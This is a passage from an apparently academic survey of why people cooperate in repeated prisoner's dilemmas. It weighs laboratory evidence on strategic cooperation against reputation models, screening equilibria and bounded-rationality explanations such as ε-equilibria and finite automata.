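Reuben and Suetens designed an experiment to separate the two motives within each person. In 2007, 180 people in Tilburg played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second mover responds to the first mover's choice. Pairs stayed together, and after each round their match had a 60 percent chance of continuing. The end was therefore random, unlike in the experiments of Cooper and colleagues and Andreoni and Miller.

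In the main treatment, players chose before they knew whether the current round was the last. The first mover chose one action in case the match continued and another in case it was ending. The second mover made four choices, one for each combination of the first mover's action and whether the match was ending. The computer then revealed whether the round was the last and carried out the relevant choices. Players learned what their partner had done but not what the partner would have done otherwise.

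This design removes the problem of expectations for second movers. A second mover is asked what she would do in the last round if the first mover cooperates, so she doesn't have to guess the first mover's choice. If she would cooperate with a cooperator in earlier rounds but defect on one in the last round, her cooperation is strategic.

| Second mover's plan | If the match continues | In the last round | Share of plans |
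|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | 44% |
| "Reputation building" | copy the first mover | defect | 33% |
| "Strong reciprocity" | copy the first mover | copy the first mover | 6% |
| Always cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | 5% |
| Other | | | 13% |

Reputation building produced 57 percent of second movers' cooperative actions, always cooperating 17 percent, and strong reciprocity 14 percent. More directly, the full list of plans shows that in 48 percent of them, the second mover would cooperate with a cooperator while the match continued. In about 34 percent, she would do so but defect on the same cooperator in the last round. So about 70 percent of second movers' willingness to return cooperation depended on there being another round.

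First movers seem to have understood this. In 42 percent of their plans they cooperated if the match continued and defected if it was ending, even though none had yet been cheated when making the first of these choices. Cooperation was 33 percentage points lower in last rounds than in earlier ones. Reuben and Suetens attribute 18.6 points of this drop to first movers who expected defection, 13.6 to second movers who had been cooperating strategically, and less than one point to second movers responding to the first movers' defections. The first movers' pessimism was mostly correct, because most second movers were not willing to return cooperation to the end.

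Asking people for conditional plans might change how they behave, so Reuben and Suetens ran two control treatments. In one, players knew before choosing whether the round was the last. In the other, second movers also saw the first mover's choice before responding. Outcomes did not differ significantly from the main treatment, but with only 30 pairs in each treatment, moderate differences might not have reached significance. The percentages above also come from only 30 second movers.

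"Reputation building" in this experiment means any cooperation that stops when no more rounds remain, which is broader than what Kreps and colleagues meant. Mutual cooperation earned each player 22 and mutual defection earned each 15. If only one player defected, the defector earned 33 and the cooperator 10. With these payoffs, egoists who know each other to be egoists can cooperate only if the chance of another round is at least (33 − 22)/(33 − 15), or 61.1 percent. Reuben and Suetens set the chance at 60 percent to try to rule out the retaliation that sustains cooperation in endless games.

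That is a very narrow margin. Suppose both players will cooperate until the last round and defect there, and will defect for good if anyone cheats earlier. A second mover who cooperates in a round before the last then expects 70 points in all, and one who cheats expects 70.5, a difference of about seven and a half euro cents at the experiment's exchange rate. Anyone who slightly overestimated the chance of another round could cooperate out of fear of retaliation, without any doubt about the partner's type.

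The narrow margin also explains why a small doubt would be enough. Reuben and Suetens calculate that a selfish second mover should build a reputation if at least 2.8 percent of first movers would cooperate in the last round with a partner who had cooperated so far. The true share was plausibly higher. Second movers who built reputations earned an expected 48.0 points, compared with 48.1 for those who always defected. The experiment therefore shows that many people cooperated strategically, but not that they earned more by doing so.

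### Making a player's past visible

If cooperation depends on doubt about the partner, removing that doubt should end the cooperation. Cox and colleagues tested this with 264 students at Ohio State University. They used Andreoni and Miller's payoffs in ten-round matches in which one player moves first in every round. In this design, only the second mover needs a reputation, and the model has a single equilibrium, which avoids the problem Cooper and colleagues had in deciding which equilibrium to test.

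In round 10, cooperating earns the first mover 7 points if her partner returns it and nothing if not, while defecting earns 4, so she will cooperate only if the chance that her partner plays tit-for-tat is at least 4/7. In round 9 the threshold falls to (4/7)², or about 0.33, because an egoistic partner may still be imitating tit-for-tat. It shrinks by a factor of 4/7 with each earlier round, so in round 1 a chance of about 0.4 percent is enough. But if she knows that her partner is an egoist, both should defect in every round.

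Each subject played five matches in the same role, with a new partner each time. The subjects knew that they could stay for a second experiment but not what it would be. Everyone stayed, and the second experiment was five more matches with new partners. In one treatment, both players could see each other's complete record from the first five matches. In the control treatment, the second mover could see the first mover's record, but the first mover could not see the second mover's. Everybody knew who could see what.

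Keeping the second part secret was important because it left second movers no reason to think that cheating a partner in the first five matches would hurt them with others. In most earlier experiments that showed people their partners' histories, players knew in advance that future partners would see what they did, so they had a reason to behave well even in the last round of a match.

| | First movers cooperating | Second movers willing to return cooperation |
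|---|---|---|
| First five matches, control | 43% | 56% |
| First five matches, records shown later | 43% | 57% |
| Last five matches, control | 53% | 68% |
| Last five matches, second mover's record visible | 61% | 73% |

Cooperation rose in both treatments, and it rose more when the second mover's record was visible. The extra rise is weak evidence on its own, with one-sided *p*-values of 0.063 for first movers and 0.071 for second movers, and two-sided values about twice as large. But the theory gives no reason to expect a rise when records expose egoists, and there is no sign of a fall.

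Overall rates can mislead here because the theory's prediction concerns only second movers whose records showed them cheating a cooperative partner. About 43 percent of second movers in the treatment with visible records had mostly behaved like cooperators in the first five matches, and seeing such a record could reasonably make a first mover more trusting.

Cox and colleagues therefore sorted the second movers by their first five matches. "Defectors" usually defected the first time their partner cooperated. "Imitators" returned cooperation at first and later switched to defection for good, as an egoist does in the reputation model. They also separated first movers who had usually opened with cooperation ("trusting") from those who hadn't. The table shows the average number of rounds first movers cooperated before their first defection in each of the last five matches.

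| First mover | Second mover's past play | Record hidden | Record visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Defector | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Trusting | Imitator | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Trusting | Cooperator | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| Not trusting | Defector | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Not trusting | Imitator | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Not trusting | Cooperator | 2.9 | 4.9 |

The imitators are the clearest test, because their records show that they had cheated cooperative partners. A first mover who reasons as the model requires should defect on an imitator from round 1. But trusting first movers cooperated for more than seven rounds, only slightly fewer than when they could not see the record. When they could see the record, less trusting first movers cooperated longer with imitators and even with defectors.

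Trusting first movers halved their cooperation with defectors. They used a partner's record to judge how long that partner would cooperate, and did not take it as proof of selfishness that made all cooperation pointless.

The second movers didn't behave as the model predicts either. It predicts that those exposed as defectors or imitators would expect no trust and defect throughout, but only 26 percent of them played as defectors in the last five matches. The figure was 30 percent in the control treatment, where nobody could see their records, so exposure made hardly any difference.

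In Kreps and colleagues' model, doubts about what the partner knows can also sustain cooperation, but they cannot easily explain this result, because Cox and colleagues told everyone that the records were visible. A more serious reservation is that tit-for-tat is not the only possible commitment type. Another type would always cooperate until round 8 and then defect, whatever the payoffs, and a record of late defection would be good evidence of it. The experiment rules out a reputation for cooperating to the very end, but players could still have a reputation for cooperating for a long time.

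Cox and colleagues propose a similar account without the equilibrium reasoning. In their model of *naive beliefs*, each player plans to play tit-for-tat up to some round and then defect. She guesses, perhaps wrongly, when her partner will switch to defecting, and chooses her own switching round to maximize her earnings given that guess. She does not consider what her partner believes about her, or whether a rational partner would switch when she expects.

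Suppose a first mover thinks her partner is equally likely to stop cooperating in any of the ten rounds or never to defect first. If both have cooperated for eight rounds, the partner will stop in round 9, stop in round 10, or never stop. The chance that he returns cooperation in round 9 is therefore two thirds, so cooperating earns 7 × 2/3, or about 4.7 points on average, compared with 4 from defecting. In round 10 the chance falls to a half and cooperating earns only 3.5, so she cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last. A second mover with the same beliefs returns cooperation for eight rounds. Even with more pessimistic beliefs, under which immediate defection is eleven times as likely as never defecting, the first mover cooperates for eight rounds and the second mover for six.

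In this model, seeing a partner's record only improves the first mover's guess about when the partner will defect. A first mover who feared immediate defection learns that an imitator cooperates for several rounds, so she cooperates longer. One who expected long cooperation learns that a defector stops early, so she stops earlier. Both predictions match the data. The model does not explain why the less trusting first movers cooperated longer with defectors, unless they had expected defectors to stop even sooner.

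The evidence for the beliefs is thin. Cox and colleagues asked about beliefs only in some later sessions, after play had ended, and got too few answers to draw firm conclusions. They rely instead on an experiment by Kagel and McGee, in which pairs of students played as teams and discussed their choices in a chat window. The teams tried to predict when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round earlier. Kagel and McGee found no sign that teams tried to pass for an irrational type.

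### Other tests, up to 2026

Some experiments do find that people imitate more cooperative types. Cox and colleagues cite Roe and Wu's (2009) study of repeated labor markets, in which workers whom the experimenters classified as selfish imitated cooperative workers when employers could see individual histories, but not when the histories were private. In that study, unlike in the Ohio State experiment, a worker's conduct could affect how employers treated him later.

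Kahn and Murnighan (1993) made players uncertain about each other's payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. According to Cox and colleagues' summary, this uncertainty increased cooperation among players for whom defection was not the dominant choice. The reputation model, however, is mainly meant to explain cooperation by egoists, for whom defection is dominant.

Experimenters can also remove the human partner. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots, so they could hardly have been cooperating out of kindness toward another person. Some still cooperated after defecting, which the experimenters treat as a strategic error, and some showed a persistent bias toward cooperation. If the same is true in matches between people, some of the cooperation that experimenters attribute to altruism may come from inattention or habit.

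In one of the most recent tests, Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2026) model a firm that can repair a damaged reputation through reform. In the model, the option to reform weakens the firm's incentive to behave well, though less so when professional managers run it. The laboratory results were in the direction the model predicts. Because the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, the experiment supports reputation models in general more than it supports the reputation-based explanation of cooperation.

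### How much of the cooperation is strategic

The experiments give fairly similar estimates of how much cooperation depends on having a future with the partner. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, experienced strangers cooperated 22 percent of the time, while players in ten-round matches cooperated 52 to 57 percent of the time. If the strangers' rate measures what people would do without a future, about three fifths of the cooperation in the matches was strategic. Reuben and Suetens estimate that 57 percent of second movers' cooperative actions were strategic, or about 70 percent if one counts only their willingness to return cooperation while the match continues.

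The agreement is encouraging because the two methods have different weaknesses. Comparing matches with one-shot games probably counts some conditional cooperators as strategic. Reuben and Suetens avoid this, but only for second movers, and in a short game with a random end. A strategic share of roughly half to three quarters seems reasonable for games like these, though it must vary with the payoffs and the length of the match.

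Reputation in the sense of Kreps and colleagues may account for much less of this strategic cooperation. Camerer and Weigelt's new sessions and Andreoni and Miller's computer treatments show that people respond to the chance that a partner is trustworthy. But Cox and colleagues' subjects kept cooperating with partners whose records showed that they would eventually cheat, which suggests that many players are only trying to judge how long cooperation will last. None of these experiments measures how much strategic cooperation comes from reputation and how much from such judgments.

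## Chan's argument that a small doubt may settle nothing

In a Johns Hopkins University working paper from April 2000, Chan questioned whether theory gives any general reason to expect that doubts about a partner's type determine how people play.

Chan considered two players, Row and Column, in a match with no last round. Row is either an ordinary rational player or a commitment type, and Column doesn't know which. Earlier theorists had proved that in some games a rational Row can secure a good payoff by copying the commitment type, however rare such types are. According to Chan's abstract, their argument applies only when one player is infinitely more patient than the other. A patient player has a discount factor, δ, close to 1. If the two are about equally patient and commitment types are rare enough, Column can resist for so long that copying the commitment type is not worthwhile for Row.

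### When one player is far more patient

The earlier results grew out of the chain-store game. *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* (Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer, 2005) uses the following payoffs, with the chain's payoff listed first.

| | Entrant stays out | Entrant enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain fights** | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Chain gives way** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

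Suppose the chain meets a new entrant in every round, and entrants think there is a 1 percent chance that it is a type that always fights. An entrant who plays only once will enter only if he thinks the chain is at least as likely to give way as to fight. If the chain then fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it is the type that always fights. At most six entrants can come in before that probability passes one half, and after that nobody enters. A patient chain can therefore average nearly 2 per round in every equilibrium by always fighting. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a general version of this in 1989.

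A single entrant who plays in every round is harder to deter, because he may accept losses now for later gains. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, an early version of an article published in 1993, proved that he can't hold out forever either. Since he discounts the future, he will enter against a chain that keeps fighting only if he expects it to give way fairly soon. Whenever it doesn't, he becomes more convinced that it is the committed type. The number of rounds in which he enters therefore has a limit, K, which depends on the prior and on the entrant's patience but not on the chain's. The chain's average payoff in any equilibrium is at least 2δ^K, where δ measures the chain's patience. If K were 100, the guaranteed average would be only 0.73 per round for a chain with a δ of 0.99, but 1.98 for one with a δ of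 0.9999.

Because K grows with the entrant's patience, the guarantee is worth little unless the chain is much more patient than he is. The entrant might also want a reputation for always entering. Schmidt shows that if both players might be committed types, whichever is sufficiently more patient has the advantage.

Schmidt's theorem needs one more condition, *conflicting interests*. When Row commits to the action she would most like to commit to, Column's best reply must give him no more than the floor he could guarantee himself anyway. An entrant who stays out gets 0, which is his floor, so no threat of later punishment can stop him from staying out. In other games, such threats can keep Column resisting. Schmidt gives an example in which Row would earn 10 per round if she could commit publicly. In one equilibrium, Column deliberately plays the wrong action in one round out of twenty, and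 Row averages only about 9.5 even if she is extremely patient. Column fears that if he stopped, he might be facing a third type of Row, who would respond by playing the bad action forever.

Schmidt left open whether Row could do much worse than 10 without that third type, when Column suspects only that she may be committed.

### How Column screens out imitators

Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas answered the open question in 1997 for two equally patient players, using a game in which both players want the same outcome.

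| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both players want Up and Left. Suppose both have a δ of 0.99, and Column thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Row is a type who always plays Up. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 5*, sets out an equilibrium in which they still waste a very long time before playing Up and Left.

The game starts with a screening phase of fixed length, in which Column plays Right and both players get nothing. In each round of this phase, a rational Row usually plays Up but sometimes plays Down. If she plays Up every time, the players switch to Up and Left for good when the phase ends. If she plays Down, she reveals that she is not the committed type. The two can then, for example, play Down and Right until the phase would have ended, and Up and Left after that. Row therefore loses nothing by revealing herself, so she is willing to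 mix. But if Column happens to play Left in the round when she plays Down, they play Down and Right forever.

This threat keeps Column playing Right. If he plays Left, he gains a point when Row plays Up but loses all future coordination when she plays Down. In the last round of the phase, that coordination is worth 99 points to him, so Row needs to play Down only 1 percent of the time to deter him. In the first round, it is further off and worth only about 18 points, so she must play Down about 5 percent of the time.

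Since a rational Row nearly always plays Up, Column learns little from seeing her do so. The phase can last 172 rounds, during which his belief that she is the committed type rises from 1 percent to about 95 percent. Row's average payoff, discounted to the start of the match, is 0.18, compared with the 1 she could have had if Column had trusted her from the beginning.

More patience doesn't help Row if Column becomes more patient too. When δ is 0.999 for both players, the screening phase can last 1,724 rounds, and Row's average is again 0.18. A more patient Column cares more about losing future coordination, so Row can deter him by playing Down less often. He then learns more slowly, and the phase lasts longer.

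If both players are very patient, this equilibrium can hold Row's average payoff down to 1/(1 + ln(1/q)), where q is the prior. This bound is 0.30 when q is 10 percent and 0.07 when q is one in a million. To push her payoff down to 0.01, q would have to be about 10⁻⁴³. A theorem that holds for "sufficiently small" doubts may therefore require doubts far smaller than any that real people have, although other equilibria might not require such extreme values.

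One may also doubt that two people would behave like this. Both would gain by skipping the screening, and Pei notes that the result fails if we exclude equilibria that the players would want to renegotiate. It also fails if Row might be a type who mixes among all her actions.

The order of moves also matters. Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci proved in 2012 that reputation is valuable again in games like this one if the players move in turn. Suppose Column plays Left and Row sees it before she chooses. Late in the screening phase, she can get nearly 1 by playing Up, as the committed type would. She will punish Column only if doing so also gets her nearly 1. But in this game Row can get nearly 1 only if Column does too, so the punishment does not hurt him.

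### When reputation still matters between equally patient players

Chan's abstract describes the same mechanism. Column screens out the rational Row by choosing an action that gives her a low payoff when she imitates the commitment type. Chan proves that the folk theorem holds for equally patient players even when both have a small amount of private information, so such doubts rule out almost nothing.

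Cripps and Thomas (2000), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, found much the same in a more general model of uncertainty about a player's payoffs. Even a tiny doubt can abruptly change the set of equilibria if the player with private information is far more patient than the other, but a small doubt changes the set little if they are equally patient.

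Chan's theorem has two exceptions. Cripps and colleagues say that one covers games in which the commitment action is dominant. Pei adds that the action must give Row the highest payoff she can get while Column gets at least his floor. Suppose Row is in the last round in which she is supposed to mix. If she plays the commitment action, she gets the best possible payoff from then on. Any other action earns her less now and cannot earn her more later, so she will not mix. Column then has no reason to wait, and the screening unravels.

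The other exception is games of *strictly conflicting interests*, in which Row's commitment action gives her the best payoff she can hope for and gives Column no more than he can guarantee himself. The chain-store game is an example, and Cripps and colleagues show why an entrant there cannot hold out as Column did in the game with common interests.

Suppose that the entrant will enter one last time, and that he will stay out forever if the chain fights. Fighting earns the chain 0 now and 2 in every later round, while giving way earns it 1 now. The chain will mix between the two only if they are worth the same, so its later rounds after giving way must be worth one point less in total than if the entrant stayed out for good. In this game, the entrant can gain at most what the chain gives up, so if the chain gives way he gets 1 now and at most 1 more later, however patient he is. He loses one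 point if the chain fights, so he will enter only if the chain gives way with probability of at least one third.

In the common-interest game, the corresponding probability was 1 percent with a δ of 0.99, and it shrinks toward zero as δ approaches 1. Here it stays at one third, so each time the chain fights in that last round, the entrant's belief that it is committed rises by at least half. With n rounds of entry to go, the entrant's reward is at most 2n points, and the chain can keep him entering by giving way with a probability of about 1/(2n + 1). Starting from a prior of 1 percent, an entrant can hold out for at most about 7,850 rounds in equilibria of this kind. This limit does not grow with patience, so those rounds hardly matter to a patient enough chain. Cripps and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium of a game with strictly conflicting interests, the rational player's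 payoff approaches the highest she could hope for as both players become more patient.

Their result is less robust than Schmidt's because it requires that only one player have private information and that types other than the rational and committed ones be unlikely. Cripps and colleagues consider a type of Row who would richly reward Column for resisting until discounting had halved the value of a point, which takes about 69 rounds when δ is 0.99. If Column thinks he is likely to be facing that type, he may resist for at least that long, and the delay substantially lowers Row's payoff however patient the players are.

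### What this means for the prisoner's dilemma

Schmidt's theorem guarantees nothing useful in the prisoner's dilemma, as Schmidt himself points out. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, Row's best single action to commit to is defecting, which earns her 350. Defecting also holds Column to 350, the lowest payoff she can force on him, so the game formally has conflicting interests. But Row can get 350 without any reputation. Her problem, in Schmidt's words, is "to commit to cooperate".

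Committing to tit-for-tat would solve that problem, but Schmidt's theorem does not cover this commitment. Column's best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate, which earns him 800 per round, far more than the minimum he can guarantee himself. The threat of losing that payoff can keep him from playing his best reply.

The exceptions to Chan's theorem do not help Row either, at least if we use Pei's fuller statement. Defecting is dominant, but to qualify it would also have to earn her the most she can get while leaving Column his floor of 350 points per round. That maximum is 912.5, which she could get by exploiting Column just often enough to bring his average down to 350. If she defects and Column replies by defecting, she gets only 350.

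Kreps and colleagues proved in 1982 that in a long match with a known end, even a 1 percent chance that Row plays tit-for-tat rules out constant defection. In an endless match between patient players, the same chance raises the average Column can guarantee himself only from 350 points to about 354.5, if he cooperates until Row first defects. By Chan's theorem, if the probability of a commitment type is small enough, nearly every outcome above the floor remains possible, including outcomes close to mutual defection.

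The difference comes from what happens after Row reveals that she is an egoist. In the 1982 model, backward induction then implies that both players get 350 in every remaining round. Column therefore cannot earn anything later by exposing her, which limits the losses he will accept to do so. In an endless match, two players who know each other to be egoists can still cooperate a lot, a little or not at all. An equilibrium can therefore reward Column for resisting until Row reveals herself, and punish him for trusting her too soon. Without this range of possible outcomes, he would not keep screening her for so long.

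Chan's result therefore undercuts the general argument that a doubt about the other player's motives must by itself determine how rational people play. It does not refute the 1982 model, which gets its strong conclusion from the known last round as well as from the doubt. Nor does it offer another explanation of cooperation in ten-round matches, because when Chan's egoists cooperate, they do so in a game with no last round from which to start a backward induction. Using reputation to explain cooperation between two particular firms or states requires knowing how long the relationship will last, how patient each side is and how likely each thinks the other is to be committed.

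Laboratory matches fit Chan's assumption of equal patience better than Schmidt's assumption of unequal patience, since both subjects play the same ten rounds and add up their points in the same way. But even in the game with common interests, a Column player with a δ of 0.99 and an initial prior of 1 percent would complete less than 6 percent of the screening phase in ten rounds.

### Choosing the type chooses the outcome

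Reputation theory can also allow many outcomes when the match has a known end. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a suitable type of player, however rare, can support almost any outcome of the infinitely repeated game in a long finite match.

Their simpler construction uses a type who follows an agreed pattern as long as both players keep to it, and otherwise defects for the rest of the match. For example, Row might exploit Column in every fourth round and average 850 points to his 600. Suppose each player thinks there is a 1 percent chance the other is such a type. If Column breaks the pattern, he gains some points at once and then gets 350 per round. If he keeps to it and Row turns out to be an egoist who breaks it first, he loses at most about 1,000 points in total. If she is the committed type, he gains about 250 points for every remaining round. One percent of that gain exceeds the possible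 loss when more than about 400 rounds remain, and Row needs fewer because she earns more from the pattern. In a match of 10,000 rounds, two egoists could therefore follow this lopsided pattern for at least 9,500.

Other types, with the same probability and in the same match, would support equal cooperation throughout or a pattern that favors Column. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that one can still argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how plausible the irrationality behind it is. Tit-for-tat does well on this test and a type who insists on being exploited in every fourth round does badly, but that judgment comes from what we know about people, not from the theorem.

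Schmidt objects that Fudenberg and Maskin allow only one particular kind of "craziness" at a time. Players who are unsure about each other should consider many types, and in games of conflicting interests a sufficiently patient player's guaranteed payoff then holds whatever the other types are. However, this defense of reputation theory fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where the guaranteed payoff is only 350.

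Adding more types can remove a clear prediction. In *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, Wolitzky (2011) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which players can also offer each other binding agreements. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. If each player might be a tough type who defects and accepts nothing less than an agreement worth 1, rational players get exactly 1 in every equilibrium, however small the chance of a tough type. Wolitzky then adds a soft type who makes the same demand but sometimes gives in. If soft types are nine times as common as tough ones, a rational player's payoff can be anything between 0.1 and 1.9. When a player imitates the tough type, her opponent thinks she is probably soft and keeps waiting for her to give in. This result depends on the ratio of soft to tough types, even if both are rare.

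### Doubts about the evidence

In all these models, players may disagree only about who they are facing, and they interpret what they see correctly. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) drops the assumption of correct interpretation in the setting most favorable to reputation, where one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once.

In Vong's example, a firm chooses high or low quality, and customers see only a noisy signal of its choice. The signal is good 80 percent of the time if quality is high and 20 percent if it is low. If customers know that the firm is an ordinary profit seeker, its average payoff cannot exceed about 1.67. If they think it might be a type that always chooses high quality, and they understand the signals, a patient firm can get nearly 2 in every equilibrium, even if such types are very rare.

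Suppose customers believe a committed firm would produce good signals slightly more than 80 percent of the time, say 80.1 percent. An ordinary firm that always chooses high quality will produce them 80 percent of the time. Over a long enough record, customers will see that this fits their idea of an ordinary firm better than their idea of a committed one, and they will not give it credit for commitment. Vong proves that the patient firm's payoff then cannot exceed 1.67 in any equilibrium. This holds however small the customers' mistake is, provided the firm is patient enough for that size of mistake. But the reputation effect survives if customers can still attribute the signals to some committed type, even one they have slightly wrong.

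Vong's theorem does not apply directly to the prisoner's dilemma experiments, because subjects see exactly what their partners did and the matches are far too short for such a small mistake to matter. But the theorem shows that reputation depends on another assumption, that a subject knows how an egoist would play. A subject whose partner has cooperated for eight rounds may think he has met a conditional cooperator, or an egoist who plans to defect in round 9. The reputation model uses this assumption to fix how much weight he gives to each explanation.

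## Other ways selfish players can cooperate until near the end

Backward induction rules out cooperation only if players are selfish and sure of each other's selfishness. They must also take every gain, however small, be able to carry out any strategy, share the knowledge of which round is last, and reason all the way back from it. The one-round game must also have only one equilibrium. Economists have relaxed each of these other assumptions while keeping players who start out selfish and have no doubts about each other's motives.

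The ideas below can be tested against Cooper and colleagues' Iowa results, in which cooperation stayed high through round 9, then fell sharply to 23 percent in round 10, similar to the rate in one-shot games. Limits on memory or foresight make no difference in a game with one round, so most of these ideas don't explain the one-shot cooperation.

### Players who ignore small gains

Against a partner who plays grim for ten rounds, the most a player can gain over full cooperation is 200 points, by defecting in the last round. That averages 20 points a round, or 20 cents in all at the Iowa stakes. In the 1980s the economist Roy Radner studied players who accept any strategy whose payoff is within some small amount, ε, of the best one. A pair of strategies that both players accept on these terms is an *approximate equilibrium*. Two players who ignore an average gain of 20 points a round can cooperate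 in all ten rounds.

Drawing on Radner's analysis, Friedman and Oprea (2012) argue in *A Continuous Dilemma* that waiting to defect is nearly a dominant strategy in a long match, even for a player who is quite pessimistic about the partner. Suppose you plan to cooperate until round 10 unless your partner defects first, and you don't know when he will. If he defects earlier, you lose at most 550 points compared with the best reply: the 200 you could have gained by defecting one round before him, and the 350 you lose when he cheats you. That limit is the same in a match of any length. You can lose far more by defecting too early. If he would have cooperated for nine rounds and you defect in round 3, you get 5,050 points instead of a possible 7,750.

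Whether a gain counts as small depends on when players judge it. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, point out that Radner measured gains from the start of the match. If players discount the future, a gain in the last round of a long match looks tiny from round 1 but full-sized when that round arrives. In the paper's example, players who judge each gain when they could take it defect in every round, unless they are willing to ignore the entire gain.

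In round 10 of an Iowa match, defecting against a cooperative partner gains 200 points in all. A player who passes up that gain behaves exactly like a conditional cooperator with a warm glow of 200. Mailath and his co-authors prove a general version of this equivalence: an approximate equilibrium in which players judge gains at the time corresponds to an exact equilibrium of a game whose payoffs differ by at most half the amount they ignore. Ignoring small gains, judged at the time, therefore explains last-round cooperation but is hard to tell apart from a mild taste for cooperating. It also explains little of the cooperation between strangers. When only 22 percent of others cooperate, defecting gains about 317 points on average, so a player would have to ignore some 32 cents rather than 20.

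Radner also considered players who judge a gain by its average over the remaining rounds. Suppose they ignore gains of up to 50 points a round. If both plan to cooperate through round 7 and defect afterwards, the most either can gain by departing from the plan is 200 points, by defecting in round 7. That is 50 points a round over the four rounds left, so they keep to the plan. They would not keep to a plan to cooperate through round 8, because defecting in that round gains 200 points over three rounds, or about 67 a round. These players can therefore cooperate in all but the last three rounds of a match of any length. This fits high early cooperation and a late collapse, but many Iowa players cooperated through round 9, which requires ignoring 100 points a round. The theory also predicts no cooperation in the last round. Mutual defection from the start is also an equilibrium, which is consistent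 with a third or more of players defecting in round 1 but does not explain why they expected their opponents to defect.

Friedman and Oprea tested the idea by changing how often players could act while keeping the total stakes the same. Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played more than thirty 60-second games, each with a new partner. The experimenters divided the minute into one to sixty rounds, or let players switch at any moment. With the easiest payoffs, waiting to defect could cost a player up to 20 cents with two rounds, 5 cents with eight and less than a cent with sixty.

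Once behavior had settled, mutual cooperation almost never occurred in one-round games, and its rate was still close to zero with two rounds. The rate was about 30 percent with eight rounds and approached 80 percent in continuous play, where players could switch at any moment. Sixty rounds produced nearly as much cooperation as continuous play, and the rate rose almost linearly as the rounds got shorter.

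Radner's analysis predicts this pattern, but so does the reputation model, because a smaller prior is enough to sustain cooperation in longer matches. Continuous play may also have its own effect. When players can switch at any instant, there is no second-to-last moment to reason back from. Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe proved in 1989 that, under a suitable refinement of equilibrium, players in such a game cooperate at all times.

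### Players with limited memory

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman assumes that players still optimize exactly but are limited in the strategies they can carry out. He models a strategy as a *finite automaton*, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action, and the partner's action determines the next state. The number of states measures how complex the strategy is. Always defecting takes one state, while grim and tit-for-tat each take two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

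A machine needs ten states to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. A partner who plays grim cooperates in all nine of those rounds, so the machine can keep track of the round only by moving to a new state each time. If it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same cycle and never defects. A player with nine states therefore cannot defect for the first time in round 10. She can do so in round 9, but then she gains 200 points at once and loses 450 in the last round. So if both players have between two and nine states, cooperating throughout a ten-round match is an exact equilibrium, even though both are selfish and know the length of the match.

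Neyman's theorem is more surprising because it covers machines that can easily count the rounds. In a long enough match, nearly full cooperation is an equilibrium even if each player may use N² states, or N³, or any fixed power of N. The equilibrium has to use up the memory that players could otherwise count with, for example by making each player remember and exactly follow a long, irregular sequence of moves.

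The limit on states must be tight enough to rule out some strategies. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman shows that the ordinary equilibria return once the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the match. In a ten-round match, 1,023 states are enough to carry out any strategy, one for each sequence of moves the partner might have made so far. A 100-round match requires about 10³⁰ states, whereas a limit of 100³ allows only a million. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, limiting one of the two players in this way is enough. The possible payoffs in long matches then approach those of the folk theorem, so mutual defection also remains possible.

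This is hard to believe as an explanation of the laboratory results. The players could count to ten, and the sharp drop in cooperation in round 10 shows that they knew where they were in the match. The nine-state example fits the high early cooperation but predicts no drop at the end.

Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, restricts strategies more severely. In his *simple Nash equilibrium*, a player chooses one probability of following a rule and must use it in every round. If the rule is grim, a player who wants some chance of defecting in round 10 has to accept the same chance of defecting in rounds 1 to 9. A rare lapse is about equally likely to come in any round, so on average it leaves half of the other rounds, (N − 1)/2, for the partner to punish it. Each punished round costs R − P, and the lapse itself gains T − R. Both players following grim to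 the end is therefore an equilibrium exactly when

(N − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

With the Iowa payoffs, the condition is 450(N − 1) ≥ 400, which holds when N is at least 2. In a two-round match, following grim for certain gives 1,600 points, and following it with probability 0.9 gives about 1,590. A player who could choose freely in each round would cooperate in the first, defect in the second, and get 1,800. With Andreoni and Miller's payoffs (T = 12, R = 7, P = 4), the condition holds for matches of five or more rounds.

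The formula correctly makes cooperation easier in longer matches and when temptation is weaker, and it rules out cooperation when N = 1. But it allows full cooperation in round 10, so it misses the endgame effect. The result also depends on the choice of rule. In Seven's version, a player who departs from grim also cooperates while her partner is punishing her, so she cannot choose to defect in every round. If the single probability is instead the probability of cooperating, whatever has happened before, then neither player's conduct affects the other's, and the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

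### A last round that is not common knowledge

Suppose an experimenter gives one player the number 10 and the other the number 5. The match lasts as many rounds as the higher number, in this case 10. Each player knows that the two numbers differ by five and thinks the partner's number is equally likely to be higher or lower. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007) ran a similar experiment in *Time to Defect*.

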